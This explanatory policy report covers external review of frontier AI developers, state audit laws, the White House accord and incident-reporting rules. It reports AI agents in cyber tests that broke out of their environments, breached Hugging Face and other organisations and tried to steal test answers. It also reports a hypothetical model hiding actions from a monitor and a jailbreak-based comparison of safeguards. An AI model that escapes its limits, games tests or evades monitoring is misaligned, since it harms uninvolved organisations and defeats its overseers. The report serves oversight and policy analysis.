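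METR objected that the wording of Anthropic's public statement hid how close the estimate was to the threshold. It could raise this objection only because it had seen the private report. An auditor who checked only whether the public statement was false would probably have passed it. Cotra, a colleague who was not part of the METR team, went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold, in a comment quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

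#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published study, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz notes that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration. The public therefore knows that METR saw no clear obstacle, but not which obstacles it considered or how it ruled them out.

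Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who serves as its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is serious, because publishing details of how it speeds up its research could help rivals do the same and so increase the danger that METR was studying. But those details are commercially valuable too, and an outsider cannot tell whether a particular redaction was made for safety or for commercial reasons.

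METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. It did not endorse Anthropic's reasons, according to Brinsa, and said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

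Cotra had warned about this situation six weeks earlier. She wants readers to be able to judge the evidence for themselves, so that they have to trust only that the evaluator isn't lying. They could then judge the evaluator too, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

### One review across four companies

Redactions on this scale can be avoided. METR reported in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that no company had removed anything important to its conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise.

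The pilot assessed the risk that AI agents working inside a company might deliberately cause harm. Over four weeks from 16 February, METR tested internal models with access to their reasoning and reviewed unpublished evidence about how the companies controlled their agents. Its findings covered what harm the agents could do, why they might try, and whether the companies' defences gave them the chance. METR also surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about their use of AI at work.

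METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The companies decided what unpublished evidence METR could disclose, but they had no editorial control over the public report. Covering four companies at once gives the public a broader picture than a study of one, and it makes a company's refusal to take part more conspicuous. But METR had less time for each company than it later spent at Anthropic.

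The outcome for redactions may have differed more because of the subject than because of the companies' attitudes. Evidence that an agent could get around a monitor is embarrassing but would not help a competitor train a better model, while figures on how fast each part of training is improving might.

### Tests by government institutes

Governments may have an advantage over private evaluators because they can handle classified information and do not depend on developers for funding. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test frontier models, mostly by agreement with the developers.

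In September 2025, OpenAI published an account of work by CAISI and the British institute on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws. Its testers combined them with an attack on the AI agent itself to take control of the computer the agent was using, which worked about half the time. OpenAI had at first thought the flaws were harmless because of its other defences, but fixed them within one business day of CAISI's report. The British institute looked for ways around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. For this work, it had access to unpublished prototypes of the safeguards and to model versions without some of the usual restrictions.

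Developers can't control who tests a model that anyone can download. In the same month, CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The results call for some caution because CAISI is part of the US government, which sees China as a rival, but other researchers can download the DeepSeek models and repeat the test.

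In June 2026 an executive order also set up a classified US government assessment of how capable models are at cyberattacks, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains. If a model scores above a classified threshold, the government asks participating developers to provide it for up to 30 days before they first release it to selected partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. That is longer than METR had with Mythos 5.1. But the public can't see the tests, the threshold or the definition of a covered model.

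The federation objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts limit outside work, so they don't need developers' money. The extra step would take time and resources, and the government would still make the final decision. The public would also have to rely on people with security clearances, much as readers of METR's study rely on METR.

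### Who chooses, who pays and who can redact

Anthropic has unusually detailed rules for external reviews of its risk reports. The company chooses the reviewer after consulting its board, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. The reviewer must have experience with tests for dangerous abilities, including the ways such tests can mislead, and must have incentives to be candid.

| Anthropic's written rule | What happened in METR's reviews |
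|---|---|
| The reviewer has no financial interest in Anthropic and does not depend entirely on AI companies | METR took no payment for the acceleration study, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models |
| The people doing the review, and their superiors, have no family, romantic or household ties to Anthropic staff | METR says some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies |
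| Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days | Two reviews of the August report appeared 67 and 83 days after its publication |
| The reviewer may publish anything that isn't confidential | Anthropic could veto the October review but did not; in November it could redact anything non-public |
| The reviewer assesses whether the redactions are reasonable | In November METR listed important gaps but did not endorse Anthropic's reasons |

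These differences are not necessarily breaches, because the rules apply when the policy requires a review or the Trust requests one, and METR's reviews of the August report appear to have been voluntary. Anthropic also calls external review an experiment, since there are no well-established organisations or procedures for it.

The October review in the table had the weakest formal protection. It covered the August report's section on misaligned AI, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, described it as relatively lightweight because they had seen only the internal version of the report. Under terms agreed before Anthropic announced its new arrangements, the company could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The November study had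 much better access, but most of its key evidence is missing. A contract shows only what a company may do to a review, so readers need the reviewer's own statement to learn what the company did.

Nearly three months is a long time for a review when models change every few weeks. By the time METR published its assessment of the July models, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and was about to release Mythos 5.2. But a strict 30-day limit would have ruled out an eleven-week investigation. One team can hardly do both a quick check and a deep study, which is an argument for having several evaluators.

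Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people and is too close to the company socially. METR works in a research centre that also hosts some staff of AI labs, and Gyges thinks that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to recuse itself over conflicts of interest. Anthropic's own conflict-of-interest rule is narrower and covers partners and housemates but not friends or former colleagues.

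METR's published criticisms of Anthropic are evidence that these ties do not keep it quiet. METR wrote that Anthropic's February argument did not support its conclusion, that the company had miscounted a survey answer, and that the August wording was less informative than it should have been. But outsiders cannot know whether METR softened or left out other criticisms.

The more difficult objection, as Gyges points out, is that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. When Anthropic's chief executive proposed embedded evaluators, he compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisor after an unfavorable report. METR also needs companies to supply access and computing resources for much of its work, so it has something to lose even without payment.

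### Whether a negative finding changes anything

Outside reviewers have no vote in Anthropic's decision whether to go ahead with a model. METR criticised the February report in May, when Opus 4.6 had been on sale for about three months. Anthropic corrected the report, and since METR agreed that the risk was very low, there was no reason to withdraw the model. The case therefore doesn't show what would happen if a reviewer concluded that a model was too dangerous to keep on sale.

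The November study came closer to a real test. Three days before METR published the study, Anthropic warned investors that it might soon meet the automated-research threshold, and five days after publication it told them that it had. METR may have influenced this decision, because its staff had been working with the company's researchers since August, but Anthropic based the decision on its own expectations. The timing fits equally well with METR having changed Anthropic's mind and with both having read the same data.

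Technical findings have had clearer effects. OpenAI repaired the flaws in ChatGPT Agent in a day because CAISI could demonstrate a working attack and the repair was easy to make. By contrast, reasonable people can dispute a finding that research is accelerating dangerously, and acting on it might mean slowing down the whole company.

Mowshowitz wants Congress to see METR's full report, including what Anthropic removed, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company. Legislators would then have evidence that the public lacks, without Anthropic having to reveal it to competitors.

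## Rules and pledges that require audits

Anthropic chooses to let METR review it, but starting in 2028, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act will require the largest developers to have an independent audit every year. Six companies have also made an unenforceable promise to the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, a year earlier than Illinois requires.

### The Illinois audit duty

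The duty applies to large frontier developers, meaning companies that pass both the compute threshold and the $500 million revenue test. It starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

The act, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, requires the auditor to check compliance only with Section 10, which contains the rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of the risks from internal use, and false statements. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as covering the act's obligations in general, but the act's wording is narrower. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. The auditor will still see part of the incident process, because a framework has to explain how the company identifies and responds to incidents.

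The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists.

The independence rules are mostly about money. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the company chooses its auditor and can replace it the following year. The act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether free use of a company's models, which METR has received from Anthropic, would count. Friendships and former jobs don't disqualify anyone, though the report must name the people who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest.

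The company must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the act. The company can require the auditor to read them on the company's premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. The act doesn't mention interviews with staff or access to the models, so an auditor may have to argue that it reasonably needs these too.

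The report must state whether the company has "substantially complied" and explain any material deviations. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

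The company redacts the report itself, under the rules that apply to its other published safety documents. Officials can ask to see the report, but the act allows the same redactions in their copy. Another clause exempts any unredacted copies the state holds from public records requests, so the legislature apparently expected officials to obtain some, though the act doesn't specify how.

### One audit year

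Suppose Larch's developer hires an auditor in January 2028, then breaks its ten-week rule in March by releasing the successor after three weeks of attacks on the filter.

The auditor first turns the framework into a list of checkable promises. For the ten-week rule, it asks for the experts' contract, the dates of their access to the model and the record of the release decision. These records show the breach within a day or so. The auditor then checks the company's other releases and asks who had the power to stop them, to find out whether the breach was an isolated case.

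The auditor's questions don't all have the same yardstick:

| Question | What the auditor measures the answer against |
|---|---|
| Does the framework cover all ten required topics? | The act |
| Did a transparency report appear by the time of the release? | The act |
| Did the company send the state its summaries of internal risk? | The act, or a schedule the company proposed |
| Were its public statements about risk accurate? | The facts, with an exemption for reasonable good-faith errors |
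| Did the company test for dangerous abilities as promised? | Only the company's own framework |
| Did the model get the promised safeguards? | Only the company's own framework |
| Was the filter attacked for long enough? | Only the company's own framework |

The last three questions have the most to do with whether the model is dangerous, and the company writes its own standard for them. The auditor can recommend better ways of ensuring compliance, but the act doesn't require anyone to assess whether three weeks, or ten, is enough.

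If the auditor delivers its report on 1 March 2029, the company has until 31 March to publish it, so the public might not learn about the shortened test until almost 13 months after the release. By then the company may have replaced the model. The delay could be longer, because the act requires a company to hire an auditor every year but sets no deadline for finishing the audit.

### The clause that California dropped

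California nearly adopted an audit requirement first, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added one to SB 53 in July 2025, to begin in 2030. The committee argued that the public shouldn't expect developers to assess themselves honestly, just as a teacher wouldn't let students grade their own exams. It chose a late start because commenters had warned of a shortage of qualified auditors, and it hoped that a guaranteed market would produce more.

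The California clause was stricter than the Illinois act in several ways. The auditor, rather than the company, would have sent a summary to the Attorney General, and the summary would have had to present the outcome fairly. An auditor that broke the rules could have been fined up to $10,000, while Illinois has no penalty for auditors. California's auditor would also have had to identify any part of the company's safety policy that was too unclear to check. For example, if a company promised to test its filter for "an appropriate period", the audit report would have listed that phrase. Illinois doesn't explicitly require this. But California would have kept the summaries out of public records and released only anonymised information in an annual report.

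The clause lasted less than two months. The bill's author had removed it by a hearing on 11 September "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and the state's Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wanted further changes. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Assembly passed the version without audits by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate agreed by 29 to 8.

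*California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published in Transformer, argued at the time that removing the audits weakened OpenAI's complaint that regulation would stifle innovation. Ten months later, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois act, whose audits start two years earlier than California's would have.

### New York and the EU

New York's current law doesn't require an audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms. As in California, a large developer only has to disclose its use of outside assessors, so a company that used none could comply by saying so.

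Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and couldn't find a suitable evaluator, in which case they have to allow for the extra uncertainty. Companies review their own compliance with their frameworks rather than having it audited. A company that operates in both the EU and Illinois will therefore need both an external evaluation and a compliance audit.

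Illinois also tried to protect its audits from weaker federal rules. All three states let a company meet some duties by complying with an equivalent federal regime, but Morrison Foerster notes that only Illinois requires that regime to include independent audits.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which have both signed the EU's Code, are not among them. Each company that trains and releases frontier models should set up four layers of control:

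1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They should also stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

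The third layer is more demanding than the Illinois audit in one respect. If a company perfectly follows its procedure for filtering dangerous questions but the filter still doesn't work, an Illinois auditor could accept that, while an auditor under the accord should not.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. California could still penalise a company for skipping the accord's audit if the company had written that audit into its safety framework. A company that falsely claimed to have had the audit might also break the state's rule against misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

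The accord originally had no deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would form their internal teams and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee review compliance by then. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed to announce a timeline for their technical controls by the end of December.

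The companies have four weeks to hire auditors, but the standards for the controls that the auditors will assess aren't due until a month later. This order could work well if the auditors help expose weak standards before the companies adopt them, but it could also mean that companies hire auditors before anyone has agreed what the auditors' job is.

Stan notes that the companies have not set a deadline for the auditors to finish. The announced commitments also don't define independence or specify which models an audit covers, whether it includes models that a company uses only internally, or how much access the auditor gets. The auditor reports to the board committee, but the companies have not announced any commitment to publish the results or send them to the government. A company could therefore meet every December and January deadline without an outsider having tested any of its controls,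 and the public might not know.

### Are there enough auditors?

Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that the Illinois act describes a profession that doesn't exist. Because of the same concern, California's committee allowed more than four years for one to develop, while Illinois has allowed about 18 months.

The number of people needed may be fairly small, though. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took about half a year of one person's work. If a full compliance audit took ten times as much work, and ten companies had to have one, the audits would need about 50 people working full-time for a year. Much of the work, such as comparing logs with promises, calls for ordinary auditing skills. But few people both understand frontier models well enough to recognise a misleading log and have no close ties to the companies.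 Since the AI companies employ many of the people with this knowledge, auditors will often have to recruit from the firms they audit.

Requiring audits doesn't guarantee a wide choice of auditors, as financial auditing shows. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2008 that four firms audited 98% of the largest American public companies. In a market that concentrated, a regulator may hesitate to ban a bad auditor because its clients would have no other auditor to hire. Frontier AI could easily end up with even fewer auditors.

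### What would they audit against?

"Generally accepted auditing standards" is an accounting term for established rules on planning an audit, gathering evidence and reporting the result. An AI auditor can borrow much from these rules. American accountants also have standards for checking compliance with non-accounting rules, and these standards require objective, measurable criteria. An auditor who applied them strictly could refuse to give an opinion on a promise to test for "an appropriate period". Such refusals would partly replace the clarity check that California dropped, but only if auditors were willing to displease their clients.

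A standard for which failures matter is harder to borrow from financial auditing. Financial auditors often start with the rule of thumb that an error below 5% of profit is unlikely to be material, although the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned them in 1999 not to rely on it alone. AI safety has no comparable rule of thumb. For example, Anthropic's biological filters missed its contractors' chats for eleven months. An auditor could call this immaterial because contractors are less likely to be terrorists, or material because a safeguard the company had described was partly switched off for nearly a year. The Illinois act uses the words "material" and "substantially" without defining either for an audit.

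California's vetoed SB 1047 would have created a board to set auditing standards. Illinois gives no public body that job, so the first auditors and their clients will largely work out the standards between them.

### Who keeps the auditor honest?

An auditor that depends on its client for income has a reason to be lenient. A well-known example is Arthur Andersen, which approved the accounts of the energy company Enron before the company collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. A US Senate subcommittee concluded in 2002 that Enron's board had failed to ensure the auditor's independence.

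Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It barred auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit, put independent directors in charge of hiring auditors, and required the lead partner on each audit to rotate after five years. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors' work. Illinois has not explicitly adopted any of these four measures, although its ban on financial interests might cover some consulting contracts. The act allows auditors to collect a yearly fee from the client, which gives them a reason to keep the client happy.

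Some evidence suggests that inspecting auditors helps. Some countries blocked American inspectors for years, which allowed Phillip Lamoreaux to compare auditors of foreign companies listed in the US. He found in 2016 that auditors open to inspection more often reported serious weaknesses in their clients' controls and doubts about whether clients would survive. The countries may have differed in other ways, but the result is consistent with inspections making auditors more careful.

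The best experiment on auditing took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Esther Duflo and three colleagues changed how factories got their environmental auditors. Factories normally chose and paid their own. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some readings. They reported in 2013 that these auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and that the factories polluted less. Because the changes were made together, the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed.

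Illinois could copy much of this. It already plans to charge large developers for the cost of running the act, and a similar fee could pay for state-assigned auditors. Random assignment would matter less than in Gujarat because there would be perhaps ten clients and very few auditors, but developers would no longer decide whether to rehire an auditor that had criticised them.

### False assurance

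A clean audit can make people less careful if they misunderstand what it covers. On 24 February 2023, the accounting firm KPMG gave a clean opinion on the accounts of Silicon Valley Bank's parent company. Regulators closed the bank 14 days later. The accounts could follow the rules while the bank was in serious danger because the rules allowed it to value bonds at roughly what it had paid if it planned to keep them until they matured. The company disclosed in the notes to its accounts that these bonds were worth about $15 billion less than that, nearly as much as its $16 billion in equity.

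An audit of a frontier developer could fail in the same way, and more easily. Unlike a bank, which follows accounting rules that someone else wrote, an AI developer writes most of the rules that its auditor will apply.

Audits also miss much of what they are supposed to find. External auditors were the first to detect only 3% of the 1,921 workplace frauds in the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 report, compared with 43% for tips. These figures exclude frauds that audits deterred, so they don't show that audits are useless, but they suggest that an annual audit can't replace protection for whistleblowers. The audits are often weak too. In 2023, the American oversight board found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits it inspected. The board tends to choose risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

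The board could find these failures because it can examine the auditors' working papers. In Illinois, nobody is responsible for inspecting an AI auditor's work, and the public will see only the company's redacted version of the audit report. The state agency must publish its first report on the act, with any recommended changes, by 1 January 2029. Since the first audits have no deadline, the agency may have to write that report before seeing any audit results.

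## How incidents are reported, and to whom

Incident reports are supposed to reach officials within days, whereas an audit of a frontier developer may reach the public more than a year after the events it covers. California already requires these reports, New York and Illinois will from January 2027, and developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice have agreed to a more detailed version. A report is useful only if someone notices the event, decides that it qualifies, tells an official who can act on it, and passes on what others need to know. The most serious known incidents of 2026 became public because the companies involved chose to disclose them, not through these reporting systems.

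### What counts as an incident

The three states define a critical safety incident in the same words. Under the enacted text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), it is any of the following:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without authorisation, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
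- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Amendments to the draft of SB 53 described earlier narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put it. Stealing the weights of even the world's most capable model would now count as a critical safety incident only if someone was injured as a result.

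Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed, and it covers deception by the model, not by its users. So the user who got past Larch's filter with harmless-looking requests would not trigger a mandatory report in any of the three states. Larch's developer could still file a voluntary report.

Under the EU's AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act doesn't clearly define "incident". According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), draft guidance from the European Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs, particularly one with actual or potential negative consequences.

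The Code of Practice also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of weights, whether by an outsider or by the model itself. The Code therefore covers the kind of incident that happened in 2026 much more broadly than the state laws do. Its legal reach is somewhat uncertain, because the Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions, and the Act's list of harms doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches.

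### Who decides, and when the clock starts

In all four systems, the developer is the first to decide whether an event qualifies. Members of the public can also report incidents to the states, but officials only have to review developers' reports. The public is also unlikely to know when a model has deceived its developer's monitoring system.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
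|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that it happened, or having facts that support a reasonable belief | Having facts that support a reasonable belief | Becoming aware that the model was involved |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Same | No separate deadline |
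| Who receives the normal report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Follow-up | Optional | Optional | Optional | Every four weeks until resolved, then a final report within 60 days |
| First anonymised summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 | The Code doesn't require one |

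When a reporting period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. Suppose an engineer at Larch's developer finds log entries on 1 March suggesting that Larch hid its actions from a monitor, and colleagues confirm this on 11 March. If the first entries were clear enough to support a reasonable belief, the Illinois deadline is 4 March. In California, the company could argue that it "discovered" the incident only on 11 March, which would make the deadline 26 March. The New York State Senate's text lists two starting points joined by "or" and doesn't specify whether the earlier one counts, so a company there might also try to wait for confirmation.

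The Code's reporting deadlines, in the version published in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, depend on the type of incident. Developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or a breach of fundamental rights. The deadline is shorter for a cybersecurity breach than for a death, probably in part because an attack can still be spreading and may reach more systems within a few days. Each period starts when the developer has good reason to suspect that its model caused the harm, so the developer can't wait for proof before reporting.

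A state report can be very short. California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The company doesn't have to explain the cause or describe what it has changed. The EU's first report also covers the victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. The final report must add a root cause analysis and any relevant patterns, including data on near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A near miss alone doesn't require a report in the EU either.

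### Who may read a report

California's Office of Emergency Services must review each report from a developer. The office or the Attorney General may then send the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The act gives the office no new power to investigate or to demand further documents. It also doesn't require anyone to warn the victims, or other developers whose models might have the same weakness.

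California exempts the reports from its public records law, and New York and Illinois have similar exemptions, so the public can't obtain them. New York's office can pass reports to other government bodies at its discretion (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), and they remain confidential there. The EU's Code requires companies to publish summaries of some safety documents, but not of incident reports.

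California's legislature justified keeping these reports secret by finding that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold a description of how someone got past a biological filter, but a weaker one for withholding the fact that a named company had an incident, especially once the company has fixed the problem. The exemption still covers the whole report and has no end date.

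From 2027, California will produce an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. Anonymous totals work well for traffic accidents because there are many of them, but there are only a few frontier developers. A report detailed enough to be useful could reveal which company had the incident, so officials may leave out the details. New York's and Illinois's annual reports will also recommend changes to their laws, which could be more useful than the totals.

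### The break-ins of 2026

On 11 July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organisation's systems on their own from start to finish.

OpenAI was using the agents to test how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one more capable, unreleased model. During the test, they exploited a software vulnerability and then breached Hugging Face (Sinkewicz, *OpenAI says AI model hacked another company's systems during internal test*, 2026). They were trying to steal the answers to the test (Fortune, *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, 2026). About 1,200 agents found a message board, and 700 of them joined the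 attack, according to Mission Local. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, KQED reported, and it was at first unclear whether the agents had taken customers' data.

The public learned about the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July, five days after it happened, and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July, ten days after the attack, that the agent was its own. The public could have waited much longer to learn whose models were responsible if Hugging Face had not detected the attack or had kept quiet about it.

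Nine days after OpenAI's statement, Anthropic disclosed similar cases in which three Claude models had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests and entered the systems of three real organisations (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing*). The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure may have made it easier for Anthropic to come forward, or prompted it to check its own tests. About six weeks later, on 10 September, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the company had found a fourth case.

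Outside evaluators can have the same problem. The company Irregular builds imitation networks to test models' hacking skills, and some of them were connected to the real internet in the summer of 2026. *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026), an article in the conservative outlet Blaze Media, reports that models being tested for Anthropic and OpenAI were among those affected, and criticises Irregular for not revealing the extent of the damage. Some of these cases may be the ones Anthropic disclosed, so adding them to the total could count them twice. The three state laws apply only to companies that train frontier models, so Irregular has no duty to report under them. The developers would have to report, and they can do so only if their evaluator tells them.

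### The Hugging Face attack under four sets of rules

California's law was in force in July, but it did not require OpenAI to report the attack. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that it "did not meet the threshold". The four categories show why:

| Category in the state laws | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Access to a frontier model's weights, with death or injury | No known injury, and the target was another company's servers |
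| Harm from a catastrophic risk | An autonomous cyberattack is one of the listed dangers, but nothing suggests more than 50 serious casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control, with death or injury | OpenAI arguably lost control, but there is no known injury |
| Deception of the developer that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The deception category comes closest to covering this case. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke the models into escaping its controls, so the exception for tests might not apply. Stealing the answers would also have misled OpenAI about how capable its models were. But breaking out of a test environment through a software flaw isn't obviously a "deceptive technique" against the developer, and officials would have to agree that the attack showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Snow's answer implies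 his office did not think the case met all these conditions.

If the same attack happened in 2027, New York and Illinois would probably reach the same conclusion, because their definitions are identical. Their 72-hour deadline applies only to events that meet those definitions, so it wouldn't help. Anthropic's cases would probably fall outside the state laws for the same reasons.

The result is different under the EU's Code, which OpenAI has signed. An attack on another company's servers is a serious cybersecurity breach on any ordinary reading, so OpenAI would have had five days to report it after learning, or having good reason to suspect, that its models were involved. OpenAI could object that the attack caused none of the serious harms listed in the AI Act, but staying silent on that basis would be risky. However, the Commission could not yet impose fines in July.

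An earlier version of California's law might have covered the attack, since it included loss of control that caused damage without injury. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, thinks it was a mistake that the narrower law didn't cover the attack. On 22 August, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards". The company had opposed the law before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

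In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) also argue that the case shows a need for stronger information-sharing requirements. A simple amendment would make any unauthorised access by a model to an outsider's systems reportable, whether or not anyone is hurt. Officials might then receive some trivial reports, such as one about an agent that opened a single misconfigured web page, but that seems acceptable when so few companies have to report.

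A faster confidential report would not by itself have informed the public sooner. Even if OpenAI had discovered the attack on the day it happened, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 26 July, five days after the company's public statement. Mandatory reporting is still useful because it doesn't depend on a victim noticing the attack or on a company deciding that disclosure would help its reputation.

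### Public incident databases

Anyone can look up the attack in the AI Incident Database as incident 1604. The entry gives the date, lists the models involved, and links to 12 reports. Unlike the state systems, the database also names the companies involved, and researchers can use it to look for patterns across companies.

The database has no legal power to obtain information, so its editors rely on what journalists, companies and victims have made public. It therefore covers incidents that the law leaves out, such as this one, but can miss an incident that only the developer knows about. The number of entries is a poor measure of how dangerous AI is becoming, because it rises when journalists pay more attention. State reports could include events that never reached the news, but the states plan to publish only totals, which researchers can't match to individual entries.

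### What aviation does differently

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach procedure for Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no good system for telling other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The US aviation regulator set up a reporting programme the following year and promised limited immunity to people who used it. Pilots were still reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reported them within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. The programme has since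 received more than two million reports, many of them about near misses.

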